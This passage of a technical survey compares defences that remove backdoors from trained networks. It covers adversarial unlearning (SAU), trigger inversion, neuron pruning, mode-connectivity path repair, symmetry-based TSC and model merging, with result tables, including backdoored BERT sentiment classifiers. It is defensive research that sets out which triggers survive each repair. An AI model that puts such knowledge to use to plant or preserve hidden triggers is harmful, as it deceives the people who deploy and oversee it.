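| Input-Aware | 63.4 / 32.7 | 1.3 / 88.5 | 56.1 / 24.9 | 0.3 / 42.3 |
| Smooth trigger | 21.8 / 64.4 | 4.2 / 81.5 | 88.0 / 6.8 | 1.0 / 35.9 |
| SIG | 1.3 / 55.2 | 1.7 / 58.0 | – | – |
| SSBA | 2.2 / 77.3 | 1.8 / 85.8 | 74.8 / 14.3 | 0.1 / 36.4 |
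| WaNet | 3.4 / 89.1 | 1.0 / 90.3 | 94.9 / 3.9 | 85.8 / 10.4 |
| Average | 15.3 / 65.8 | 2.5 / 79.7 | 84.2 / 9.3 | 14.6 / 33.6 |

On both datasets, SAU had the lowest average ASR of the seven defences tested. Average clean accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.0% to 90.4%, but fell from 56.3% to 52.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Even when half of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, SAU reduced ASR to below 5% for each of the three attacks tested.

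SAU does less well on recovered accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it stopped almost all blended attacks, but the model classified only 25% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50% of clean images. The shortfall was larger in VGG19, an older type of network. After SAU repaired a VGG19 model trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, ASR was 0.1% and clean accuracy was 86.7%, but recovered accuracy was only 32.8%. Across six attacks on VGG19 models trained on GTSRB traffic signs, SAU had a lower average ASR than Neural Cleanse (2.5% against 3.9%) but only about half the recovered accuracy (39.9% against 78.5%).

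L_unlearn probably contributes to this, because it rewards any answer other than the backdoored model's. It can't be the whole explanation, since the same loss gave good recovery for most attacks on CIFAR-10 with the newer network.

### Is the choice of examples responsible?

SAU differs from ordinary adversarial training in both its search and its unlearning loss. To separate their effects, Wei and colleagues tried all four combinations of search and loss on Tiny ImageNet, training for 20 passes and averaging over five runs.

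| Search | Loss on the examples found | BadNets (accuracy / ASR, %) | Blended | Smooth trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | SAU | 50.6 / 0.3 | 51.5 / 1.0 | 51.3 / 0.7 |
| Shared examples | Ordinary | 37.2 / 0.3 | 38.4 / 1.8 | 36.7 / 0.2 |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.1 / 28.6 | 53.2 / 69.2 | 52.6 / 68.7 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.7 / 2.5 | 46.4 / 38.0 | 46.7 / 13.7 |

Searching for shared examples removes the backdoor. It reduced ASR to below 2% with either loss, while ordinary adversarial training left ASR as high as 38%.

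Searching for shared examples doesn't protect clean accuracy, however. With the ordinary loss, training on these examples reduced accuracy by about nine points more than ordinary adversarial training did. Replacing that loss with the SAU loss raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points. This makes sense because moving a badly distorted image out of one wrong class is much easier than classifying it correctly.

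The SAU loss worked badly with the ordinary search, probably because it is zero whenever the backdoored model classifies the perturbed image correctly. The model would then learn nothing from many of the examples that an ordinary search finds. SAU's search and loss therefore depend on each other. The claim that unrelated adversarial examples cause the drop in accuracy is only partly right, because how the model unlearns an example matters at least as much.

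### A trigger outside the search

The one clear failure in SAU's main results is against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR was 85.8% after repair. Wei and colleagues blame the assumption that the trigger lies in S. They measured the largest change WaNet's warp makes to any pixel value in each image, then averaged over images. The average was 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU worked, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The search limit was 0.2 on both datasets.

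The explanation is plausible, and methods that don't search for pixel changes within a fixed limit, such as Neural Cleanse, did much better on the same model. I-BAU also failed, but it failed against every other attack on Tiny ImageNet, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of trigger size.

Other results fit the explanation less well. A white BadNets patch changes a dark pixel by almost 1, about five times the limit, yet SAU removed that backdoor on both datasets. Wei and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 repairs with a limit of 0.1. WaNet's average of 0.172 was well above this limit, but ASR still fell from 89.7% to 3.1%. Clean accuracy ended at 86.2% instead of 91.3%.

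Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, ran SAU as a baseline with its benchmark settings. They attacked Tiny ImageNet with WaNet too, and SAU left an ASR of 3.9%. They built the backdoored models with different code, so their warp may have been weaker, but the result shows that SAU doesn't always fail in this setting.

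SAU can also fail for reasons unrelated to size. With 5% of the Tiny ImageNet training images poisoned, it left the smooth trigger with an ASR of 44%, although it had almost eliminated that trigger's effect at 10%. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, also at 5%, it left SIG with an ASR of 73%.

The assumption is therefore sufficient for the bound but not necessary for a successful repair. Perhaps perturbations inside S can activate the same internal features as a larger trigger, so unlearning them disables both. A defender can't rely on this, and the theory doesn't guarantee it. Wei and colleagues suggest searching over several kinds of perturbation at once, and they report that SAU can be extended to oversized triggers. The bound doesn't restrict the shape of S, but a larger S gives the search more unrelated weaknesses to find, which is the problem SAU was meant to reduce.

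### Separating ordinary features from the trigger's

Limiting pixel changes requires guessing what the trigger looks like. Several defences instead rely on how the trigger affects the network's internal activity.

Backdoor trigger inversion by decoupling benign features (BTI-DBF), which Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, first identifies the features that the network uses to classify clean images. It does this by learning a mask over the features in a hidden layer, so that the selected features are enough to classify clean images and the rest are not. To reconstruct triggers, it then trains a generator network to alter clean images so that the selected features change little and the others change a lot. The defender fine-tunes the model on these altered images with their correct labels.

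This approach doesn't need the target class, so it avoids Neural Cleanse's loop over classes, and the generator can produce a different change for each image. The approach assumes that the network processes the trigger through features largely separate from those it uses for ordinary images, so an attack that mixes the two would undermine the first step. Xu and colleagues found that triggers reconstructed by earlier methods differed considerably from the real ones, even in hidden features, and reported that their own method removed backdoors more effectively.

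### Searching in hidden activations

Iwahana and colleagues work with trigger-activated changes instead of pixels. A neuron's trigger-activated change is its activation on a triggered image minus its activation on the clean version. A defender without the trigger can't measure these changes, so the method estimates them in the last hidden layer, just before the network calculates its class scores.

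Let z_i be the activations of that layer for clean image i, and w_j the final weights for class j. For each class k, the method finds the smallest single shift s that moves every clean image into class k:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(z_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

The condition means that class k scores at least as high as every other class, ignoring constant bias terms, as the paper does. Because the final layer is linear, the problem is convex. It has a single best solution that standard software can find reliably, unlike a search over pixels. Only the most resistant image for each competing class matters, which leaves one condition per class.

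The method then flags a class whose shift is unusually short, much as Neural Cleanse flags an unusually small patch. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned class's shift was 2.3 to 2.9 standard deviations below the mean for all six attacks, and no other class's shift was more than 0.6 below the mean. The cut-off has to vary with the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues used −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where even a clean model had a class at −2.45.

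Finally, the method fine-tunes the model on the clean images and on the same images with the flagged shift added to their activations, using the correct labels for both. In these tests, with ResNet-18 and a 5% clean set, the results averaged over six attacks were:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.2% | 2.4% |
| GTSRB | 94.2% | 93.9% | 2.4% |
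| Tiny ImageNet | 62.2% | 58.9% | 0.4% |

In the same tests, SAU removed slightly more of the backdoor on CIFAR-10 (1.1%) and GTSRB (0.1%), but its accuracy was lower (90.0% and 92.9%). The new method did worst against BadNets on CIFAR-10, leaving an ASR of 10.9%.

Iwahana and colleagues also tried skipping the detection step and using the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step. Average ASR on Tiny ImageNet rose only to 3.9%, but accuracy fell from 58.9% to 53.8%. Both versions used the same loss, so this is more direct evidence than SAU's ablation that unlearning irrelevant changes reduces accuracy.

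The method assumes that the trigger moves different images in roughly the same direction in the last hidden layer, and that this movement is close to the smallest one that reaches the target class. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the movement must be small because triggers are small, but a network can greatly amplify a small change in its input. The similarity they measured between the estimated movement and the real one is better evidence. The detection step also assumes a single poisoned class, and they leave backdoors with several target classes to future work.

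### Perturbing neurons instead of inputs

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, removes backdoors without searching for the trigger. It relies on the idea that the neurons responsible for a backdoor are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Slightly scaling the weights of a backdoored network can make it classify clean images as the target class.

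ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights w. With small perturbations δ of the mask, and leaving aside similar perturbations of the bias terms, it solves

minimise over m: α · loss(m · w) + (1 − α) · [the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss((m + δ) · w)]

Both losses use only clean images. The first preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second lowers the mask of neurons that do the most damage when perturbed. The defender then removes all neurons whose mask is below a threshold. The method assumes that the backdoor depends on a limited set of sensitive neurons that the network can do without, but makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape.

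Wu and Wang reported that adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) worked with only 1% of the training data as a clean set. Later comparisons were less favourable. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for BadNets, Input-Aware and WaNet, but left it at 85% for the blended overlay and 60% for SSBA. Iwahana and colleagues found an ASR below 3% for the same three attacks and 91% for the overlay.

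On Tiny ImageNet, ANP reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.1%, where SAU had failed, but accuracy fell from 56.8% to 36.2%. Wei and colleagues measured an average ASR of 21% after ANP across all attacks on that dataset, while Iwahana and colleagues measured 81%.

Different thresholds may explain part of this disagreement. Iwahana and colleagues used 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues used 0.4 throughout, after finding it worked better than the recommended constant of 0.2. The benchmark software normally sets the threshold by trying several values on the test data, which a defender without the trigger couldn't do.

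## How can a path between two sets of weights lead to a clean model?

In parameter interpolation, the defender combines the weights of two models and trains the combination on clean images only. Unlike the defences described so far, this method doesn't search for a trigger or for sensitive neurons. It grew out of research on the shape of the loss in weight space.

### Mode connectivity

Two training runs of the same network from different random starting weights end at different points in weight space, usually with about the same low loss. Researchers call these points modes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts that researchers used to believe regions of high loss separated the modes.

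This is true along a straight line. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, then tested the models between them, which have weights (1 − t) · θ₁ + t · θ₂ for t from 0 to 1. They then trained a curve between the same two endpoints and tested the models along it. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10.

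| Network | Worse endpoint | Worst point on the line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |

With ten classes, a 90% error rate is no better than guessing. Yet a simple curve connects the same two VGG networks without any loss of accuracy. This property is called mode connectivity.

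A network with two neurons and four weights shows how a curved path between two sets of weights can keep the output correct at the halfway point when a straight line doesn't. Suppose the network's output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) · x and the correct output is x. One network produces x using only its first neuron (a₁ = b₁ = 1, the other weights 0), and another uses only its second (a₂ = b₂ = 1, the other weights 0). Halfway along the straight line between them, all four weights are 0.5 and the output is only 0.5x. On a path that bends outwards, all four weights can be about 0.71 at the halfway point, which gives the correct output x.

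Separately trained networks differ in much the same way, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary and neurons in the same position learn different functions in each run. Averaging the weights then mixes unrelated neurons. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight line between two models typically works only if they share the early part of their training or their neurons are matched first.

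The models along a curve also compute different functions from the endpoints, not just the same functions with different weights. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a model at t = 0.4 or beyond, the ensemble made as few errors as an ensemble of the two endpoints. A repair depends on this difference, because if every model on the path computed the same backdoored function, they would all have the backdoor.

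Methods for finding a good curve aren't guaranteed to work on every type of network. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that existing methods are not robust and proposes one that works on more architectures.

### Fitting the curve to clean images

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, turned mode connectivity into a repair. The defender has two models of the same architecture, both possibly backdoored, and a small clean set. The models are the fixed endpoints θ₁ and θ₂ of a quadratic Bezier curve:

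θ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ_mid + t² · θ₂

θ_mid is a third full set of weights, and it is the only part that the defender trains. It pulls the curve towards itself, but the curve doesn't normally pass through it. The aim is to make the average clean loss along the curve small:

minimise over θ_mid: the average over t from 0 to 1 of loss(θ(t))

Each training step has three parts.

1. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights θ(t).
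2. Run a batch of clean images through that model and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), which is θ_mid's share in the model, and move θ_mid a short way in the opposite direction.

After training, the defender picks one value of t and keeps the model at that point. At t = 0.1, the model's weights are 81% first endpoint, 18% trained middle point and 1% second endpoint. At t = 0.5, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%.

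Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages collected during training. A new point on the curve has no such averages, so Garipov and colleagues collect them with one extra pass over the data. *DHBE* (2023), which tested the path repair as a baseline, used the whole test set for this pass, whereas a real defender would have only the clean set.

### Results with two backdoored models

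Zhao and colleagues trained both endpoints on the same data, with a BadNets patch (a white block) on 10% of the images. They used VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. The two VGG endpoints trained on CIFAR-10 had clean accuracies of 85% and 87% and attack success rates of 99.9% and 98%.

The clean set came from the test images, and the evaluation used 5,000 other test images. Path training and fine-tuning each ran for 100 passes over the clean set. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

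| Dataset and network | Method | 2,500 clean images | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Path, t = 0.1 | 88 / 1.1 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Path, t = 0.2 | 87 / 0.6 | 77 / 2.3 | 67 / 5.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 85 / 0.7 | 83 / 20 | 72 / 18 |
| SVHN, VGG | Path, t = 0.7 | 95 / 2 | 87 / 9 | 75 / 22 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93 / 11 | 89 / 30 | 77 / 61 |
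| SVHN, ResNet | Path, t = 0.2 | 96 / 2.5 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 96 / 14 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |

For VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and the path repair both almost eliminated the backdoor, but the path repair left the model four percentage points more accurate with 2,500 images and 17 points more accurate with 50. In the other three settings, the path repair's main advantage was a lower ASR. With 250 SVHN images, both repaired ResNets were 89% accurate, but the trigger still worked on 63% of images after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% after the path repair.

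Zhao and colleagues write that the path was consistently more accurate than the baselines, but their figures don't support this. With 250 images, fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 ResNet gave 83% accuracy, compared with 77% for the path, but left a much higher ASR. Pruning followed by retraining also kept accuracy high, at 88% for VGG with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, but left an ASR of 43%.

The comparison also depends on the learning rate used for fine-tuning, which sets the size of each training step. Zhao and colleagues tried several rates on the CIFAR-10 VGG model. A rate of 0.05 reduced ASR quickly but lowered accuracy more, while 0.01 preserved accuracy but left an ASR of about 40% with 1,000 images. This sensitivity is a disadvantage for a defender who can't measure ASR.

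Path training was less sensitive. Zhao and colleagues trained ten curves for the CIFAR-10 ResNet from different starting values of θ_mid, with learning rates between 0.005 and 0.02. With 2,500 images, average ASR was 0.8% to 1.2% at the four points they tested on the curve, and accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. All ten runs used the same backdoored models as endpoints, so they do not measure how much the result depends on the endpoints.

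The repaired models generally classified triggered images correctly too. Away from the endpoints, the error on triggered images changed along the path in a similar way to the error on clean ones. The repair also worked against an all-to-all attack, and when one endpoint was trained on data with 30% poisoned images and the other on data with 10%. But all of these backdoors used a small white block as the trigger, which is also one of the easier triggers for other defences to handle.

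### Why the backdoor disappears between the endpoints

A path can lead to a clean model largely because of its training objective. Mode connectivity gives reason to expect low loss only on the task the curve is trained for. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks damages every function they perform, including the backdoor. Training θ_mid on clean images restores ordinary classification, but the objective does not reward restoring the response to the trigger. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained a curve on poisoned data, as an attacker who knows about the defence might, the trigger worked along the whole curve.

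A rough calculation suggests why even t = 0.1 can be far enough. If the trigger's signal passes through one chain of neurons across VGG's 16 layers, and θ_mid and the second endpoint add nothing to that chain, each layer keeps 81% of the signal. After 16 layers, about 3% remains (0.81^16 ≈ 0.03). Real networks are more complicated, and batch normalisation can restore a weakened signal, but small changes in every layer still compound.

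Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they tested whether any move of similar size would also produce a clean model. They added random noise to each weight of a backdoored model, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints in that weight. The 1,000 noisy models typically had low accuracy and high ASR. For VGG on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 21% and ASR 97%.

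This shows that a good model is hard to find by chance, but the comparison is poorly matched. Noise of this size typically moves a model by about the distance between the two endpoints, while a straight step to t = 0.1 covers a tenth of that distance. The high ASR is also ambiguous, because a broken network that puts most images in the target class would also have a high ASR. A fairer test would use smaller random steps, matched to the length of the move along the curve.

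The second explanation concerns input gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel. Near an image x_i, the loss of the model at t is approximately

loss_t(x) ≈ loss_t(x_i) + gradient_t(x_i) · (x − x_i)

If the first term is the same for every t, two models with similar gradients should behave similarly near that image. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between gradients as (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients of models on the curve were further from those of the endpoint models on triggered images than on clean ones.

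The measurement is consistent with a successful repair but doesn't explain why the repair works. The argument assumes that an image's loss stays constant along the curve. This is roughly true of clean images, but it can't be true of triggered images, because a repair works by changing their loss. A model that has stopped responding to the trigger will have different gradients on triggered images, whatever made it stop.

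### When the defender has only one model

An organisation that trains its own models on untrusted data could train twice to get two endpoints, but someone who downloads finished weights usually has only one model. For this case, Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning a copy of the model on clean data and using the copy as the second endpoint.

Their test of this version shows little, because fine-tuning alone had already stopped the trigger from working. They fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 VGG model on 2,000 clean images and then connected the result to the original model. With 250 images for the path, ASR was zero by t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than at the fine-tuned endpoint, so the defender could have kept the fine-tuned model. A more useful test would use a case where fine-tuning fails.

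The case for the method is also weaker when one endpoint is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The two share a training history, so the line between them may never leave the region of low loss. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model relying on the same misleading cues as before, and a trigger is such a cue. If both endpoints process the trigger the same way, there is no reason to expect averaging them to destroy the backdoor.

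Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, observed this directly. They connected a CIFAR-10 model with an SSBA backdoor to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself, and the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, stayed low along the curve. They also ran the single-model repair against many attacks, with a 5% clean set and t = 0.4. These are some of the results for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

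| Attack and share of poisoned training images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, 5% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 88.7% | 7.6% |
| Blended overlay, 5% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| SSBA, 5% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| SIG, 5% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| SIG, 10% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 97.4% | 1.3% |

The patch, the kind of trigger Zhao and colleagues used, is the exception among the attacks at 5%. Even the patch survived on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, where ASR was 99.7% after the repair. The repair removed SIG only at the higher poisoning rate, much as Wu and colleagues found for fine-tuning. The single-model path seems to have the same weaknesses as the fine-tuning it starts from.

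Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used the released code in another way and made both endpoints the same backdoored model. The curve is then a loop, and the formula reduces to

θ(t) = [1 − 2t(1 − t)] · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ_mid

At t = 0.3, the point evaluated, the model is a weighted average of the backdoored weights (58%) and the trained middle point (42%). This amounts to fine-tuning a second set of weights and mixing it back into the original.

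With a 5% clean set and a small Wide ResNet, the loop reduced average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 25.6%, compared with 37.4% for fine-tuning. ASR after the loop varied widely by attack, from 1.6% for SIG and 4.7% for BadNets to 64.3% for a blended pattern of random noise. Using a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint raised ASR for all six attacks, to an average of 31.8%.

Li and colleagues suggest that complicated noise patterns interfere with training the path. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the images used to train the path contain no triggers. A simpler explanation is that the two endpoints process the trigger in some of the same ways, and identical endpoints process it in exactly the same way.

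### Choosing a point on the curve

The values of t in Zhao and colleagues' results range from 0.1 to 0.7, so a defender can't just copy one of them. Clean accuracy is usually lowest near t = 0.5, the point furthest from both endpoints, while the backdoor is strongest at the endpoints. The defender wants a t just far enough from the endpoints to remove the backdoor, but can measure only clean accuracy.

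Zhao and colleagues recommend deliberately giving up some accuracy. If the defender can measure accuracy on a full clean test set, they recommend the model whose accuracy is 6 percentage points below the endpoint's. If the defender has only the clean set, they recommend estimating accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the set into five groups, training the path on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each group has served as the test. Because this estimate is noisier, they recommend a larger drop of 10 points.

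With 50 clean images, each group has ten, so one image changes a group's accuracy by ten points. Zhao and colleagues found that the 50-image set behaved very differently from the other sizes, and they advise using more images. Their results with 50 images therefore show that good models existed on the curve, but a defender with so little data might not have found them.

The rule also conflicts with the main results. For VGG on CIFAR-10, it selects a model with about 80% accuracy. The model reported for 2,500 images had 88% accuracy, which is higher than either endpoint, and fine-tuning had 84%. A defender who followed the rule would have got a less accurate model than fine-tuning produced, at a similar ASR. Some curves may not contain any point that fits the rule. On a curve between two untampered VGG models, trained with 2,500 images, accuracy never fell by more than 5 points.

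With two separately trained endpoints and a patch trigger, most models between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 had a low ASR, so a defender could choose the most accurate model in that range. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether the repair worked when the defender starts from a single model. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the repair lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points both for the BadNets patch, which it mostly removed, and for the blended overlay, which it left intact.

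## Do weight symmetry and model merging give better repairs?

The path repair often fails when the defender has only one model, because a fine-tuned copy still processes the trigger the same way as the original. A better second model would process the trigger differently or not respond to it. Researchers have tried to create such a model by reordering the suspect model's neurons, and have also tried averaging the suspect model with other people's models.

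### The same function with different weights

Consider a layer with two hidden neurons and an activation function g:

output = b₁ · g(a₁x) + b₂ · g(a₂x)

If a₁ = 2, b₁ = 3, a₂ = 5 and b₂ = −1, the output is 3g(2x) − g(5x). Swapping the two neurons together with their connections gives a₁ = 5, b₁ = −1, a₂ = 2 and b₂ = 3. All four weights have changed, but the output is the same sum in a different order for every input, including triggered ones.

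This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, each corresponding to a different point in weight space. As *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes, the channels of convolutional networks and the attention heads of transformers have similar symmetries.

Researchers mostly use the symmetry to bring networks closer together. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reorders one network's neurons to match another's, and reports that the loss then no longer rises along the straight line between two large ResNets, though this didn't work for thin networks. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), the method originally needed very wide networks and a particular kind of normalisation, but later work relaxed the normalisation requirement. For linear networks, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering can connect low-loss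 points that are otherwise unconnected.

Peng and colleagues use the symmetry to push two copies of the same network apart. A small example shows why this could help. Suppose a linear network receives an ordinary feature u and a trigger feature v. One neuron passes on both features with weights of 1, the other has all its weights at 0, and the output is u + v. Averaging these weights with those of a copy in which the two neurons are swapped gives each neuron incoming weights of 0.5 for both features and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The output is then 0.5u + 0.5v, which halves the response to both features.

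Clean images always have v = 0. Training on them can restore the response to u by raising the incoming weights on u to 1, which gives u + 0.5v. It could instead raise the outgoing weights, which would restore the response to the trigger too, so the example shows only that clean training doesn't have to restore the backdoor. If both endpoints had the same neuron order, as in the loop that Li and colleagues tested, averaging them would leave the response to the trigger at full strength.

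### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues call their method Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). It repeats these steps:

1. Run the clean set through the model and record the activations z_i of each layer for each image i. Find the reordering P that maximises Σ‖z_i − Pz_i‖², so that neurons in the same position behave as differently as possible. Reconnect the next layer to match, which leaves the model's function unchanged.
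2. Train a Bezier curve between the model and its reordered copy on the clean set, and take the model at t = 0.4. This model has a high loss on triggered images, but its loss on clean images has also risen.
3. Reorder the neurons of this new model to match the starting model as closely as possible. Train another curve between the two and again take the model at t = 0.4, which recovers much of the clean accuracy.
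4. Fine-tune the result slightly and use it as the starting model for the next round.

Finding the best order is easy because it is a standard pairing problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. Most of the computation goes into training the curves. Peng and colleagues recommend three rounds for image classifiers, which means training six curves, each for 200 passes over the clean set.

One round wasn't enough to remove an SSBA backdoor. This may be because the starting weights still make up 36% of the mixture at t = 0.4 on the last curve. Backdoors also took more rounds to remove when fewer training images were poisoned. One or two rounds were often enough at 10% poisoning, but some attacks needed all three at 1%.

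### What the theory covers

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the average loss along a curve, and this bound is higher when the activations of the two endpoints are further apart. Reordering the neurons to push the activations apart therefore raises the bound, and reordering them to match the activations lowers it. In their abstract, Peng and colleagues describe this as a proof that TSC increases the loss on poisoned samples while keeping clean accuracy bounded.

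The theorem doesn't prove the first part. A higher upper bound allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee one, since a loss of 0.1 satisfies a bound of 10 as well as a bound of 1. A smaller upper bound on the clean loss is more useful, but this one multiplies the sizes of the weights in successive layers, so it may be far above the actual loss.

The theorem also assumes that the trained parts of the curves being compared have weights of equal size in each layer, which training doesn't ensure. It compares distances on a single dataset, but the defender chooses the order using clean images, and that order may not push the activations for triggered images as far apart. The evidence for TSC therefore comes from its experiments.

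### Results on image classifiers

Peng and colleagues gave each defence a 5% clean set. The table shows their results averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and eleven on ImageNet100, all with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Clean accuracy / ASR, % | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9 / 78.7 | 81.3 / 86.7 |
| Path repair from one model | 93.4 / 70.1 | 84.6 / 84.1 |
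| I-BAU | 89.7 / 20.7 | 72.2 / 26.9 |
| SAU | 89.4 / 10.1 | 73.2 / 6.5 |
| TSC | 91.0 / 6.6 | 78.4 / 3.6 |

TSC is far better than the single-model path repair at removing backdoors, though it reduces accuracy. Its advantage over SAU is mostly consistency. SAU had the lower ASR in 11 of the 23 cases, but its ASR was above 15% in six others, while TSC's never exceeded 12.5%. SAU also reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch from 93.1% to 65.4%.

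On ImageNet100, some of the attacks had already damaged the model's accuracy, so the averages understate how much TSC lowers accuracy. TSC reduced the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 84.3% to 81.4%, and that of a model with a BadNets patch from 84.6% to 78.1%. I-BAU and SAU reduced the accuracy of the model without a backdoor to about 77%.

Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful if ASR falls below 15%, and TSC met this criterion in every supervised experiment, including those on GTSRB. The highest ASR was 14.5%, against the clean-label attack Narcissus, so TSC would have failed that experiment under a slightly stricter threshold. They don't report recovered accuracy.

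TSC also uses six curves, while the path repair it is compared with uses one. Some of TSC's advantage may come from the repetition and the fine-tuning between rounds. Testing a path repair with six curves but no reordering would separate these effects from that of the reordering.

### Encoders trained without labels

Adversarial unlearning needs correct labels, because it searches for changes that make the model's answers wrong. TSC reorders neurons without labels, and it can train the curves with whatever loss the original developer used. This lets it repair an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR use no labels, training encoders to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph.

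Developers often download an encoder and train a small classifier on its features. In the BadEncoder attack, the encoder gives triggered images features that resemble those of the target class, so the classifier inherits the backdoor. Peng and colleagues used two rounds of TSC at t = 0.25 to repair SimCLR encoders with this backdoor. The table gives the average over six combinations of encoder and classification task.

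| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 99.2% |
| Path repair | 73.6% | 18.4% |
| SSL-Cleanse | 71.9% | 3.9% |
| TSC | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| I-BAU | 39.3% | 12.7% |
| SAU | 34.9% | 6.1% |

I-BAU and SAU removed most of the backdoor but ruined the models. Peng and colleagues had to apply them to the encoder and classifier together, using labelled images from the new task, and neither method was designed for that. SSL-Cleanse, an earlier defence built for such encoders, did about as well as TSC. The path repair worked in four of the six cases and failed on both encoders when the task was reading house numbers.

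TSC's flexibility was more useful for CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions. Peng and colleagues had no SSL-Cleanse results for CLIP because that defence relies on SimCLR's training method. On every task, the path repair left an ASR of at least 96%, while TSC reduced it to at most 5.3%.

This repair used about 120,000 images with five captions each, far fewer than the 400 million images used to train CLIP but many more than the clean sets in the other tests. After the repair, CLIP's accuracy when classifying images using only the class names fell from 70.0% to 41.6% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 71.2% to 75.1% on a set of everyday photographs. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model forgot features that were missing from the repair images. All of these results come from their own tests.

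### Averaging with other people's models

Model merging is a simpler way to use a second model. Developers already merge models to combine their skills, and if all the models started from the same pre-trained network, a straight average often works without any curve or further training. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed using it as a defence:

merged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_n) / n

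They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They trained one clean copy and five backdoored copies. Each backdoored copy had a different kind of trigger and 20% of its training data poisoned. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | Averaged with the clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All six models averaged | Clean model alone |
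|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Chosen synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of the target class | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column shows the practical minimum, because altering a sentence can mislead even a model with no backdoor. Averaging five backdoored models came close to this minimum for most triggers, and did better than averaging one backdoored model with a clean one. Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at about 93% throughout.

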